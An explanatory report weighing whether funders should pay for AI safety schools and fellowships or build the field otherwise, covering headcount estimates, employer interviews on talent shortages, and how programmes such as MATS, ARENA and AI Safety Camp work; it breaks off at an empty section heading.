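# Training AI safety researchers: when to fund schools and programmes, and when to build the field in other ways

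## The decision and the field it concerns

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Technical researchers look inside AI models to see how they work, attack them to find weaknesses, or design training that makes them behave as their developers intend. Policy researchers study questions such as what governments should require of the companies that build the models. An AI safety researcher is someone who does either kind of work full-time. Field-building, which funders also call capacity-building, means increasing the number, skill or coordination of people in the field, rather than doing the research itself. Training newcomers is its most familiar form.

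An organisation that wants more and better safety research must decide how to use its money and its senior researchers' time. A small non-profit might have $1 million and two senior researchers who can each spare ten hours a week, or 240 hours in total over twelve weeks. It could bring in a group of newcomers and use those hours to supervise their first projects. It could also hire one or two experienced people, make grants to outsiders, help start a new organisation, or let the two senior researchers do their own research. It can't do all of these with the same 240 hours.

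Philanthropic funders face the choice on the largest scale, especially Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's biggest funder. Research non-profits face it when they allocate their own staff. Alongside its research, GovAI, which studies AI policy, put 74 people through a three-month fellowship in 2025, its largest number so far. AI companies face the choice too. Anthropic now offers established technical leaders a paid residency of six weeks to six months, according to Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*. A university professor chooses between taking on another doctoral student and finishing a paper. A government with its own institute, such as Britain with its AI Security Institute, can either compete for existing researchers or pay to train more.

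### What the researchers do and how they get in

Published papers give a fair picture of the technical work. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,182 about safety. Of these, 761 were about interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), 422 about red-teaming (attacking a model to expose its failures), and 398 about alignment training (shaping a model's behaviour). Only 28 dealt with control (keeping a model in check even if it is untrustworthy), scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. So a funder who worries mainly about catastrophe shouldn't assume that an additional safety researcher will work on preventing it. Conference papers miss a good deal of the work on these topics, though, because researchers often publish it in reports and blog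 posts instead.

The standard route into the field is informal. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes a would-be technical researcher who takes classes in machine learning, reads safety papers and applies for a research fellowship. Someone aiming at policy studies economics or political science, volunteers on a campaign and applies for a policy fellowship. A fellowship is a paid placement, lasting weeks or months, in which the newcomer does research supervised by an established researcher, called a mentor. Many people take a free online course first. The best known comes from BlueDot Impact, whose team of seven has reached more than 7,000 people.

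Most of the programmes on Larkin's map require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning. Programmes run once or twice a year with short application windows, so an able person who looks in the wrong month may find nothing open.

### Five terms for weighing the choice

Most arguments about training turn on five quantities, and a bakery is enough to illustrate all of them.

*Lead time* is the time from spending money on a trainee to that person's first useful work. If an apprentice baker starts in September and first bakes saleable bread without help in June, the lead time is nine months.

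A *timeline* is an estimate of how long it will be until AI of a stated level exists. It is like a baker's guess at when a new railway station will open and bring more customers. A baker who expects the station in three years has time to train apprentices, but one who expects it in six months should hire people who can already bake.

The *counterfactual share* is the fraction of a programme's successes that would not have happened without it. If ten apprentices become bakers, but seven would have learned the trade at the shop across the road, the share is three in ten. This share can affect the estimate of a programme's impact more than anything else in the calculation. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 people who took BlueDot's courses now have full-time safety jobs, and reckons that if the courses made each of them around 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is in effect responsible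 for nearly 100 careers. At 2% it would be about 20, and at 50% about 500. The 10% is assumed for the sake of argument rather than measured.

*Opportunity cost* is the value of the best other use of the same money or staff time. For example, if a bakery's head baker spends an afternoon teaching, nobody ices the wedding cakes that afternoon.

*Absorption capacity* is the number of newcomers that existing organisations can employ and supervise well. A bakery with two ovens and one head baker can use perhaps three apprentices, and even a gifted fourth would get in the way. Something like this happened in AI safety in 2022. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs a large fellowship, told Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that money was plentiful that summer and newcomers flocked to the San Francisco Bay Area, but very few of them got jobs. He thought they had come about two years too soon.

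### How large the field is

The AI safety field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, according to the most careful recent headcount (two people working half-time count as one). The true figure in late 2026 is probably closer to 2,000 and could well be higher.

The headcount comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), which lists organisations and assigns a staff number to each. It counts about 600 people in technical safety and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. Curves fitted to the data from 2010 onwards show technical staff growing by 21% a year, which doubles their number in just over three and a half years, and non-technical staff growing by roughly 30% a year.

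These numbers are all rough. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's output, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. He also assumed that every organisation had always been its present size, so Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. This inflates the early headcounts and makes growth look slower than it was. Comparing his two headcounts directly gives growth of 26% a year for technical staff, but this overstates growth because the 2025 list includes organisations that the 2022 list missed. The data support only a rough estimate of between 20% and 30% a year. When one reader suspected that growth was slowing because the curve flattened in 2025, McAleese replied that the year was not over and that the data did not include all of its new organisations.

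The level is probably too low as well. Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years keep rising as he discovers groups that already existed, and inferred that the current technical count should be 50% to 100% higher. McAleese thought this was a good point. The correction gives 900 to 1,200 technical people in 2025. Adding the 500 others and a year's growth at the fitted rates gives a total of 1,700 to 2,100 for 2026.

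80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* says the figure of 1,100 is probably too low because it covers only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety, and suggests a few thousand people instead. Benjamin Todd is confident that the number working on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) is in the thousands, not the tens of thousands. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, so this is hardly an independent check. He adds that the newer estimates 80,000 Hours commissioned remain unpublished.

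The largest gap in the data concerns the AI companies. McAleese puts the number of technical safety researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI at 85 in total. In March 2026, after the companies declined to provide figures, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai to search public profiles for safety staff at those three and xAI (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*). The firm found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, according to the full text of the column in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Although the count included temporary fellows and people who hunt for bugs in return for bounties, the three larger companies said it was too low. They did not provide figures of their own.

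Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted 9,634 authors whose relevant papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 were all about safety. Only 1,233 of them had written more than one such paper. Their definition of safety includes robustness and explainability, which Silva excludes, and most of the 9,634 presumably wrote one paper and returned to other work. Still, they already know machine learning and have done some safety work, so a funder might do better to persuade some of them to stay in the field than to train novices.

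Safety papers have multiplied much faster than dedicated staff. Silva counted 34 in 2020, 160 in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025, a rise from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers accepted by the ten conferences. A workforce growing at 20-odd per cent a year can't produce eight times as many papers in two years unless its members become far more productive. Most of the increase must come from researchers outside the organisations on McAleese's list, or from teams within them that he did not count.

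The supply of trainees has grown quickly too. 80,000 Hours reports that two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026. Growth of 21% on a base of 600 creates about 130 new technical posts a year. Doubling the base to allow for the undercount gives about 250, or one post for every eight fellows. The real odds are better, because existing staff leave and need replacing, some people attend two fellowships, and others go on to doctorates or to jobs missing from the count. Even so, the comparison raises the question of whether the field can absorb more fellows, which matters to anyone considering funding them.

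### The idea of a school

A school, as distinct from a fellowship, is a years-long course with a set curriculum that aims to produce researchers. People have repeatedly suggested such schools, at very different sizes.

The modest version dates from 2022, when the Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, ran a competition for project ideas. One entry proposed an "AI safety school", which was closer to a funded curriculum than to a school in the usual sense. The proposer argued that too few people had the skills for safety work, partly because nobody had laid out a way to acquire them. There was one good introductory course, and after that only reading lists. The school would add a sequence of courses on interpretability, value learning (how an AI system might infer what people want) and the theory of agents, along with a clear path through the technical prerequisites.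 For the prerequisites, the proposer thought it would probably be enough to find the best existing courses, put them in order and add some way of holding students to them. A funder could pay for one course at a time or for the whole school at once, and the proposer expected the second option to produce more and better material.

One list of alignment "megaprojects", things that a body with the resources of the US government might try, included an "entire school system", or at least a network of universities, devoted to alignment and rationality. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and rationality here is the deliberate practice of clear thinking. The list also included intensive training from a young age and genetic engineering. Its author admitted that nothing so extreme could work at ordinary levels of funding, and that a shortage of trainers might have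 to be solved first. That shortage rules out the most extreme proposal of this kind, to raise a million children as alignment researchers, unless someone can say who would teach them.

One critic of the list asked whether anyone can teach alignment separately from AI, and compared this to teaching safety engineering to someone who doesn't know engineering. This is a good objection to a school that teaches alignment first and hopes students will learn machine learning later. It is much weaker against the Future Fund entry, which included the technical groundwork, and hardly applies to a short programme for people who can already train a model. The same critic wanted evidence that training in rationality produces real achievement at all, and pointed out that leading AI researchers seem to have managed without it. The list's author was unsure whether people can learn "security mindset", the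 habit of looking for ways a system could fail, or whether they simply have it or don't, and wanted a proper investigation.

Funders ended up paying mostly for shorter programmes, such as fellowships. One of these, MATS, began as a part-time project of Stanford students with a pilot group of five. It places newcomers with established researchers for a few months of supervised research. MATS has published more about its methods and alumni than its rivals have, so much of the evidence on whether training works is about MATS, which may make training in general look more effective than it is.

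### What a decision-maker has to answer

The order of these questions matters, because a bad enough answer to an early one can settle the matter before the later ones arise.

1. What is the field short of: newcomers, experienced people, managers, or something other than people?
2. Which kinds of training exist, and what can each of them teach?
3. What else would the same money and hours buy?
4. Will trainees be ready before the AI systems they are meant to make safe arrive?
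5. Who will teach them, and how many can those people take on?
6. Does training create ability, or does it mostly find people who already have it?
7. How much did past programmes add that would not have happened anyway, and did they do any harm?
8. What does each additional researcher cost, compared with the best alternative?

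## Find out what the field is short of

Training newcomers helps AI safety only if the field lacks trained newcomers. If an organisation has money, desks and good research questions but nobody to run the experiments, a fellowship that trains ten capable people could give it ten new researchers. But if an organisation already has forty capable applicants for a single vacancy, and one senior researcher to supervise whoever it hires, ten more graduates would just increase the number of applicants to fifty. The teaching might be equally good in both cases, so a funder learns little from a programme's quality until it knows which kind of organisation is more typical.

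### What extra money buys when people are scarce

The economist Paul Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, worked through this problem for a whole country. For twenty years, he argued, the United States had used tax credits and research grants to raise firms' demand for scientists, without asking whether universities would supply more of them. Treat people as the only input to research. Spending on research (E) then equals the number of researchers (N) multiplied by their average pay (w):

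E = N × w

If N can't rise, any increase in E has to come out as an increase in w.

Some round numbers illustrate this for AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put technical staff at about 600. Suppose each costs $200,000 a year, for a total of $120 million, and a funder adds $12 million a year. If nobody else can do the work, the same 600 people share the extra money and their average cost rises to $220,000. If plenty of suitable people would work for $200,000, the field gains 60 researchers. The actual result is probably somewhere in between. For example, if a 1% rise in pay draws in 0.5% more people, only about a third of the extra money goes on additional researchers. The field gains about 20 of them, and the average cost rises to around $213,000.

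Romer cited Austan Goolsbee's work on American wages as evidence. Between 1980 and 1984 federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of GDP, and Goolsbee estimated that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. These are short-run estimates from data that Romer called crude, but they suggest that much of the extra spending went to people who were already scientists.

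Romer considered three replies, which apply to AI safety to different degrees. One is that money also buys equipment. Romer thought this a poor reason for a general subsidy, because equipment made up only 5% to 7% of university research spending and a government could subsidise it directly. Computing is a much larger cost in AI safety. For its autumn 2026 fellowship, MATS (2026) offered each fellow $8,000 a month for computing, compared with a stipend of $5,000. A funder can therefore get more research from the same people by paying for more computing.

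Another reply is that a subsidy might move scientists to better projects even if it creates no new scientists. Romer noted that even supporters of the American schemes hesitated to claim that officials could choose better than the market. A safety funder does claim this, and wants people to leave ordinary machine learning for safety. Higher pay therefore succeeds if it attracts an engineer who would otherwise have built a better chatbot. Because safety can draw on people already in machine learning, its supply of researchers is less fixed than the supply of scientists in general.

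The last reply is that supply catches up in the long run. Romer doubted this for American undergraduates, who took no more engineering degrees in 1995 than in 1981. Foreigners responded faster. The number of non-citizens earning American doctorates in science and engineering each year rose from about 4,500 in 1986 to 9,000 in 1995, while the number of citizens rose only from 8,000 to 10,000. Experienced professionals in other fields could similarly add to the supply of AI safety researchers, if somebody will hire them.

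Romer also showed how a country can have too many scientists for its faculty jobs and too few for private research. In the early 1980s American universities employed about 17,000 people who had earned science or engineering doctorates within the previous three years, and about half of them had faculty jobs. By 1995 there were 23,000, but still only about 8,500 had faculty jobs, so the whole increase was in postdoctoral and other non-faculty posts. Meanwhile, Romer argued, private research needed more people, a shortage that a simple count of doctorates would have missed. He blamed the government for funding training through research grants, which supported students as assistants to professors and so prepared them to become professors.

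### What employers say they lack

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They worked for AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, funders and government bodies. MATS picked these organisations from its own knowledge of the field. Teichman describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. He spoke to fewer people in governance, so his findings are firmer for technical work.

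His interviewees described plenty of able juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality suffers, so even an organisation with money can't open junior posts at will. Organisations respond by hiring only people who can set their own direction and contribute at once, and those people are usually experienced already. A bad hire uses up supervision that organisations can't spare, so they trust credentials, interviews and even publications less than the word of a colleague who has worked with the candidate. This is hard on newcomers, because the easiest way to work with such a colleague is to have a job in the field. Fellowships give newcomers another way to do it, so employers can value fellowships even when juniors are plentiful.

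Headcount can be a limit as well as supervision. Some larger organisations had room to grow but couldn't get internal approval to hire more people, so neither more trainees nor more mentors would help them.

Interviewees considered research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and scope them without constant guidance, the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. On the technical side, they also wanted people who can find their way around a large production codebase (the shared software on which a company's products run) and coordinate with other teams. AI companies separate safety research from the job of building its results into products. In that job, a change that reduces harmful answers mustn't make the model worse at coding. Companies fill these product jobs mostly from their own engineers, and Teichman notes that nobody can study this work outside the companies.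 A three-month fellowship elsewhere is unlikely to qualify anyone for it.

The main gap in governance was direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how officials make policy. Interviewees thought these candidates would learn more from a placement in a congressional office or an agency than from a policy project done in isolation. There is very little other public evidence on governance hiring.

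### How the answers changed after 2024

MATS had asked similar questions in its 2024 report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. After conducting 31 anonymous interviews, yams, Jones and colleagues sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly on an existing research agenda. Connectors create new agendas by linking theory to experiment. Amplifiers know enough to follow the research but contribute mostly by managing people and projects.

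| Type | 2024 (31 interviews) | Late 2025 (23 interviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Iterators | First choice of AI companies, small organisations and academics | Still the first choice, though employers expect AI to take over much of their work |
| Connectors | Few organisations wanted one without a strong record | Most technical organisations expect them to become more valuable within two years |
| Amplifiers | Organisations needed them once they approached 20 staff | Demand is growing, especially in governance |

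Demand for Connectors changed the most. In 2024 most small organisations were pursuing one founder's idea and had little use for a second person with ideas of their own, and yams and colleagues thought the field was attracting too many inexperienced Connectors. By late 2025 employers expected AI to run more of the experiments, which would make it more important to choose the right ones.

Employers were hiring Iterators when Teichman spoke to them, so his suggestion that it may be worth more to produce people who set agendas is still a forecast of what the field needs. Such forecasts have no tested record. The 2024 interviewees made inconsistent predictions about future needs, and when a reader asked whether anyone had checked that year's report against events, MATS replied that it had not expressly done so. Its impression was that the three types had held up, and that AI companies now wanted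 something like an Iterator with a Connector's judgement. A funder would take a considerable risk by switching abruptly to training Connectors, because Connectors take a long time to become useful and few employers want a weak one.

### Two thousand fellows and unfilled posts

Supply looks very different from what these accounts of scarcity suggest. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) reviewed what she could find on hiring from roughly the past three years. She expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet many admit fewer people than they have room for. The last two findings come from her own research, which she had not yet published.

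A programme that holds to a fixed standard can reject 97% of its applicants and still have empty places. For example, a programme with 40 places and 1,500 applicants might find only 35 whom its mentors think they could supervise well. It would accept 2.3% of applicants and leave five places unfilled.

A field can have too many junior applicants because it has too few senior researchers to supervise them. If four senior researchers can each supervise two juniors, they can offer eight junior posts, whether 80 people apply or 160. Doubling the number of trainees would not increase the number hired, but recruiting one more supervisor would add two juniors as well as the supervisor.

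The best argument for training juniors during a surplus is that they eventually become seniors. But someone has to employ them for several years first. People who finish a fellowship and then spend two years applying for jobs don't add to the supply of supervisors.

*New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) offers a rival explanation, that the problem is hiring. It draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with organisation leaders and people who work on recruitment. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked qualified to go further, yet posts stayed open for months. One candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Three organisations struggled to assess credentials from outside the field. If these cases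 are typical, a funder might do more good by paying for competent recruiters than for another course.

Most of these interviewees were trying to get into the field, so they were likely to blame the hiring process. Employers had some reason for caution. One found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. This also gives the interviewees' criticism some support, because it suggests that the organisation would have chosen badly from CVs alone.

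### Generalists, managers and grantmakers

The field may be training people for the wrong jobs. In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation argued that it was shortest of generalists, the people who run programmes, manage staff, make grants or found organisations. They counted roughly seven fellowships for non-research roles, with about 300 fellows in total in 2026. In their experience, and that of organisations they know, a research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified applicants. A non-research vacancy may attract hundreds of applications, but often five or fewer come from people who are generally competent, committed to the mission and knowledgeable about the field.

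The way people enter the field could produce this shortage by itself. Fellowships select for research ability, so someone who is fairly good at research and excellent at running things may never get in. For those who do get in, research offers a clearer career path and more prestige than other roles. When an organisation needs a director, it may promote a researcher, who could be a mediocre manager and no longer has time for research. Zurek points out that when a researcher takes over out of duty, outsiders also can't see that the organisation still needs a director.

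However, the imbalance in fellowships is weaker evidence of a shortage of non-research staff than it looks, because the mix of trainees is close to that of the present workforce. Kairos and Constellation estimate that a few hundred people do non-research work today, very roughly a tenth of the number of researchers. In their figures, the 300 non-research fellows make up about 12% of all fellows. The case for a shortage therefore depends on vacancies, for which the evidence is experience and anecdote rather than a count.

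Kairos and Constellation explain why hundreds of people may apply for these jobs without any being suitable. They say an outside professional can do "hard" operations such as law and finance with little knowledge of AI safety, but "soft" operations such as programme management require someone who can judge which projects matter. In 2024, yams and colleagues at MATS took a different view. They wrote that Amplifiers were in good supply in the general workforce, that organisations often successfully hired people with little exposure to AI safety for this work, and that special training for them might be unnecessary. They agreed, however, that too few were entering the field.

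Which side is right depends on how long a good manager from another field takes to learn this one. If a few weeks are enough, a funder should pay for recruitment. If it takes years, some form of apprenticeship makes more sense. Neither group measured this, and the answer probably differs between jobs. A programme manager can learn the main research agendas by reading and asking questions, whereas someone who has to set research priorities will struggle without technical training. Research managers, who help researchers plan and finish projects, fall in between. Zurek lists them among the hardest people to find and stresses that they needn't be great researchers themselves.

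Pay is another check on what employers say they need. Employers who badly need a certain kind of worker usually offer higher pay, but according to Zurek, technical posts typically pay better than field-building ones, and leading an organisation is often no better rewarded than doing research. Perhaps employers need generalists less than they say, or perhaps they haven't tried the simplest way to attract them, which is to pay more. If the number of suitable people is fixed, though, higher pay would mostly move them between safety organisations, as in Romer's model.

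Kairos and Constellation announced the shortage together with a programme to relieve it, the three-month Generator Residency, so they had a reason to make it sound severe. The first 27 residents came to Berkeley in the summer, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, and MATS added a track for founders and field-builders that autumn. A funder considering another such programme should find out where the participants in both ended up, because a shortage reported in April may have eased by the following year.

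Grantmakers are the smallest group. Zurek cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. This fits the figures in Bergal (2026), *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Her team at Coefficient Giving has 11 staff, a third of the foundation's AI grantmaking capacity, which implies about 33 people there. The team gave away over $150 million in 2025, or nearly $14 million per member. Hazell reports that grantmaking teams are so stretched that they often pass up promising opportunities. Zurek thought that if Anthropic went public, this would probably bring in far more money than the field was ready to manage. At the time, a prediction market put the chance of that happening by the end of March 2027 at 84%.

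It's less clear that grantmakers need special training. Some advisers treat grantmaking as a job for people with years of experience in the field, but Hazell's job at Coefficient Giving was his first full-time role in AI safety, after graduate school. An experienced safety researcher who becomes a grantmaker also leaves a gap in research, which is short of senior people. Hiring able juniors and giving them time to learn may fill grantmaking jobs with less loss to research.

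Bergal makes the broader claim that many of the people whom large safety organisations are now hiring at the margin would do more good by founding or joining organisations that build the field. Someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety nearly doubles their own lifetime effect, provided the friend finds useful work. Where applicants are competing for a limited number of junior posts, one more may only displace another, and the gain is then just the difference in quality between the two. The argument is much stronger for attracting people who could supervise or manage others. Bergal's employer has already acted on her conclusion by funding MATS, BlueDot and Constellation.

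Some evidence beyond interviews points to a shortage of information security skills. Zurek cites an analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board in which nearly half of the posts at AI companies required security skills, yet very few safety programmes train people for this work. But an advertisement doesn't show that a post is hard to fill, and AI's progress in cybersecurity may change what employers want.

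### Asking about particular vacancies

The reports on talent are only partly independent of one another. MATS produced both the 2024 and 2025 interviews. Zurek, who had been in the field for four months when she wrote, warns that she relied heavily on MATS and on Coefficient Giving's grantmakers. The field has few senior people, and several of the interviewers probably spoke to the same ones. The shortage of supervisors is still the most credible finding, partly because it is awkward for an organisation that trains juniors to report.

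A larger set of interviews would share one weakness with these. Almost any employer asked what it lacks will describe an experienced person who needs no supervision. Questions about particular vacancies make it harder to describe an ideal hire instead of an actual need. How long was the post open? Could the second-best candidate have done the job? If so, what stopped the organisation from hiring both?

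Suppose a funder puts these questions to ten organisations about their last three vacancies, 30 in all. In 16 cases the runner-up was good enough, but nobody had time to supervise a second person. In five there was no money for a second salary, and in three the organisation could not get approval for one. In the remaining six no candidate could do the job. More supervisors would help in the 16 cases, and a grant would help in the five. Training could help directly in at most six, and only if it taught the skills those candidates lacked.

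## Kinds of training programme and what each can teach

Four weeks of coding exercises can make a competent programmer much quicker at running experiments on language models, but they won't teach anyone to set a research agenda. The table compares the main forms of training, from the education of children to placements for people ready to do research.

| Form | Usual length | Entry level | Who teaches | Intended result |
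|---|---|---|---|---|
| School from childhood | Ten years or more | None | Nobody has said | A researcher raised for the field |
| Programme for gifted teenagers | About two weeks | Strong school record | Instructors and visiting speakers | Interest and contacts |
| Doctorate | Three to six years | A good degree | A professor | An independent researcher |
| Online course | Some weeks, part-time | Little or none | A facilitator | Knowledge of the main arguments |
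| Coding bootcamp | Four to five weeks | Python and some university mathematics | Teaching staff | An engineer who can run safety experiments |
| Part-time project | About three months | Some relevant skill | A project lead or mentor | A first piece of research |
| Full-time fellowship | Ten weeks to six months | Readiness to start research | A mentor | A paper, and someone an employer might hire |

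### Schools, programmes for teenagers and doctorates

Nobody has built a school that trains AI safety researchers from childhood, so any timetable for one is guesswork. Pupils would presumably study ordinary subjects with extra mathematics and programming, start machine learning in their teens and do research at the end. If a child attended from age eight to 22, the safety curriculum and first research projects might take three or four of those 14 years. Good schools and universities already teach the rest. A funder who likes the idea could therefore add just those three or four years to an ordinary education, in a programme much like a specialised master's degree or doctorate.

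Programmes for gifted teenagers are much shorter. The Atlas Fellowship, which began in 2022, gave scholarships to secondary-school students and brought them to the San Francisco Bay Area for about two weeks of classes and discussions on subjects including reasoning, science and AI. Two weeks is enough to introduce a 17-year-old to a problem and to other people who care about it, but the technical training has to come afterwards, usually from a university.

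A doctorate takes three or four years in Britain and often five or six in the United States, where students spend part of the early years in taught courses. One such course, Harvard's *CS 2881R* on AI safety (Barak, 2025), met weekly for two and three-quarter hours in autumn 2025. Students had to be comfortable with proofs, probability, information theory and basic machine learning. After the courses, a doctoral student spends most of the week on research, meets a supervisor regularly and must write a thesis that adds something new to the subject.

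What students learn depends a good deal on their supervisor. A student whose professor works on something else may learn to do research well without learning which safety problems matter. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues asked fellows what they would have done that winter without MATS. One expected to stay at university, possibly working under a doctoral student on a project less relevant to alignment.

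### Courses, bootcamps and part-time projects

Most online courses combine reading with discussion. In the *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course*, participants join a two-hour video call each week, led by an experienced facilitator, and then have four weeks for their own project, on which they can spend as much time as they like. Lens Academy, a newer course, makes the reading more active. In *Reflections on Lens Academy AI Risk Fundamentals*, one participant describes having to write down everything they could remember from a chapter before looking back at it, then answering test questions and joining a weekly discussion. The facilitator of such a course needn't be a researcher, because the job is to help people understand arguments that have already been written down.

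The best-known bootcamp is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which runs in person in London. Larkin describes it as the step that opens the research programmes to engineers. Participants spend weeks working through coding exercises, and the organisers publish the whole curriculum, so anyone can do it at home for free. Those who attend also get company, a timetable and somebody to ask when they are stuck. Exercises suit this material because a learner can usually find out within minutes whether the code works.

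Part-time project programmes let people try research without giving up a job or a degree. In AI Safety Camp, a project lead proposes a question and recruits a small team, which works on it online for about three months. SPAR, which Kairos runs, pairs participants with a mentor remotely for a similar period. In a typical week, a participant might work ten hours and attend one meeting. A researcher commenting on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* doubted that they would have entered the field without the camp, and thought MATS and similar programmes were far too small to replace it. The camp continued, and was taking applications for new teams in November 2026.

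Short residential retreats used to be more prominent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, ran a summer programme with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches techniques for clearer thinking. In August 2019, the programme's fifth year, MIRI invited mathematicians and programmers to Bodega Bay in California for two weeks. They were given an overview of CFAR's techniques and a broad introduction to MIRI's view of AI risk, and spent several days researching open questions with MIRI staff. The organisers hoped participants would better understand their own thinking and the field's disagreements, and get better at noticing confusion and producing new research.

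Two weeks is a short time for that. MIRI and CFAR also held five-day workshops for computer scientists about every two months, partly to find recruits. The workshops stopped after MIRI ended the research programmes it had been recruiting for.

### Full-time fellowships

A fellowship gives a newcomer a mentor and enough time to finish, or nearly finish, a project. LASR Labs in London puts small teams on a project for 13 weeks and expects them to take it from first idea to publication. ERA in Cambridge lasts ten weeks. Astra, at the Constellation offices in Berkeley, lasts five months and also takes people who want to found organisations.

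AI companies now run fellowships too. Anthropic planned a six-month programme for its first fellows in 2025 and later settled on four months. Anthropic says its researchers pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with their mentor, aiming for a public output such as a paper. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot that began in September 2026 and ends in February 2027. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*, each fellow must produce something substantial, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset.

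Fellows at OpenAI and Anthropic see less of how those companies work than one might expect. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's fellows have no access to internal systems. Anthropic has its fellows work mainly with openly available models and public interfaces. Fellows get useful advice from people who know the company's problems, but they don't get practice working in a large production codebase, one of the skills employers told MATS they wanted.

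### MATS, step by step

MATS now runs three cohorts a year, most of them lasting 12 weeks. The next starts on 19 January 2027 in Berkeley and London. Its seven tracks cover broad areas such as empirical research, theory or policy. Each track contains several "streams", in which one or more mentors pursue a shared research agenda.

Applicants to MATS first choose tracks and fill in a general form. Those who pass this stage, and on the empirical track also pass tests of coding and research taste, then apply to particular streams. Mentors read the applications, often interview applicants or set them a task, and rank those they would like to supervise. Applicants also rank the streams. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* explains that a matching process uses both sets of rankings to make each successful applicant a single offer, and compares the application process to applying to doctoral supervisors.

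In the largest shared stream at MATS, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects at an opening session. Fellows try some out for about a week, then submit their preferences. From the second week, MATS assigns each fellow to a project, usually with the person who pitched it as the main mentor. Among the other mentors, one security company sets the direction and lets the fellow decide how to pursue it, while another mentor proposes several projects but also welcomes the fellow's own ideas.

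Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has done the most to teach people before taking them on. In late 2023 he admitted 30 people to an online training phase of about a month. They watched him do research live, heard lectures on the main techniques, read papers in groups and programmed in pairs. Then they spent two weeks on a research sprint, also in pairs. Ten of them were admitted to the main programme, mostly based on their work in the sprint, and the accepted pairs continued their sprint projects.

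Once the project starts, a fellow works on it for 40 hours a week and meets the mentor for at least an hour a week. Halfway through, the fellow submits a research plan. In the winter of 2023–24, fellows had to state in the plan which risk from AI their project addressed, how the results might reduce it, and what they would do next. Ten former fellows graded the plans. At the end of the 12 weeks, fellows present their work to other safety researchers at a symposium.

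Fellows also have a research manager. MATS used to offer optional coaching on planning and productivity, but the coaches seldom spoke to the mentors. In autumn 2023 it tried having a member of staff meet weekly with each fellow of Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic. The staff member asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing it needed and whether the fellow had feedback for Perez. Perez received the answers in a weekly report. He thought the reports provided almost all the value of his own individual check-ins, and MATS adopted the system for everyone. In the cohort that Rocket and colleagues surveyed, the median fellow and the median mentor each estimated that research management helped them accomplish 10% more.

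About three-quarters of fellows stay on for an extension, which now lasts six or twelve months. MATS (2026) decides who may stay based on the mentor's endorsement and a review, with names removed, of the fellow's plan and presentation. During the extension, fellows see less of their mentors and have to organise more of the work themselves, and most finish their papers. Almost everyone in the 2024 extension, which lasted four months, told MATS that they had joined because their research was only gaining momentum when the main programme ended.

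MATS lasts longer than its advertised 12 weeks for fellows who stay on afterwards. A hundred fellows spend a total of 1,200 weeks in the main phase. If 75 of them stay for another 26 weeks, they add 1,950 weeks, or 62% of the combined total. A fair comparison with a fellowship that ends after three months needs to include this extra time.

For people who need even more time, MATS will offer a residency that supports them for six to 24 months while they pursue their own research agenda. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes one of the residency's three tracks as a way into the field for experienced academics and industry professionals.

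Fellows spend few hours with their mentors. A fellow who meets a mentor for an hour a week over 12 weeks gets 12 hours of mentoring in 480 hours of work. The median fellow in 2023–24 reported two hours of communication a week, or 20 hours over ten weeks. A doctoral student who sees a supervisor for an hour a week, 45 weeks a year, gets 180 hours over four years. Much of what fellows learn must come from the work they do between meetings, from each other and from research managers.

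### The attempt to write a curriculum

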